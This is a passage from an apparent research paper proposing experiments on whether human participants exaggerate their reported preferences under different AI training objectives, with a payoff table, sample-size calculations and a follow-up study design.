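A researcher can avoid guessing at people's motives by assigning them preferences, as Louis and colleagues did, and then varying the training objective. The earlier caution example would suit such an experiment. The policy is a number x between 0 and 1, and each participant wants 0 and earns €10 × (1 − x²). A computer represents a second group, which wants 1 and always reports honestly. If participants also report honestly, the policy is x = 0.5 and they earn €7.50 under every objective.

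The researcher would randomly assign participants to the average objective (r = 0), an intermediate one that lets each group's weight range from 0.25 to 0.75 (r = 0.25), or the worst-off objective (r = 0.5). Some participants could add any number from −1 to 1 to their reported loss, and others could multiply it by any number from 0.25 to 4. The table shows the most each could earn.

| Permitted misreport | Average | Intermediate | Worst-off |
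|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the loss | €7.50 | €9.38 | €10.00 |
| Multiply the loss | €9.60 | €8.89 | €8.89 |

If participants respond to incentives, they should add more to their reported losses as the weight set widens. Adding doesn't help them under the average objective, so any additions there would reflect habit or confusion. Multiplying their losses helps them under all three objectives, and most under the average one.

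Half of the participants would get a calculator that shows the result of any report, and the rest would get a one-sentence description of the objective. Comparing the two groups would indicate how much the live display contributed to the Cyprus results. Another group would receive a fixed fee whatever the policy, which would show how many false reports people make when the policy doesn't affect their pay.

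The researcher would need about 93 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who exaggerate, at the usual 5% significance level. The three objectives, two kinds of misreport and two levels of information make twelve conditions, which would require about 1,100 people, plus those on a fixed fee. The researcher should also record how much the other group loses, because a rare lie can do more damage than a common one. Later rounds could replace the computer with a second participant to see whether opposing exaggerations cancel out.

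A second study could use people's own preferences about real responses. Participants would work in small groups, learn which training objective their labels would be used for, and then use the resulting model for a month. The researcher would assign the objectives at random, so people's true preferences should be the same on average in every condition, and systematic differences between the reports would come from the objectives or from how the researcher described them. The baseline condition should use random dictatorship, under which honesty is the best policy.

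Small lies would take many comparisons to detect this way. In the compromise example, if group 1 reports C as 0.5 instead of 0.6, it picks A over C 62.2% of the time rather than 59.9%. Detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 6,600 comparisons of A with C in each condition, and more if each person answered several of them.
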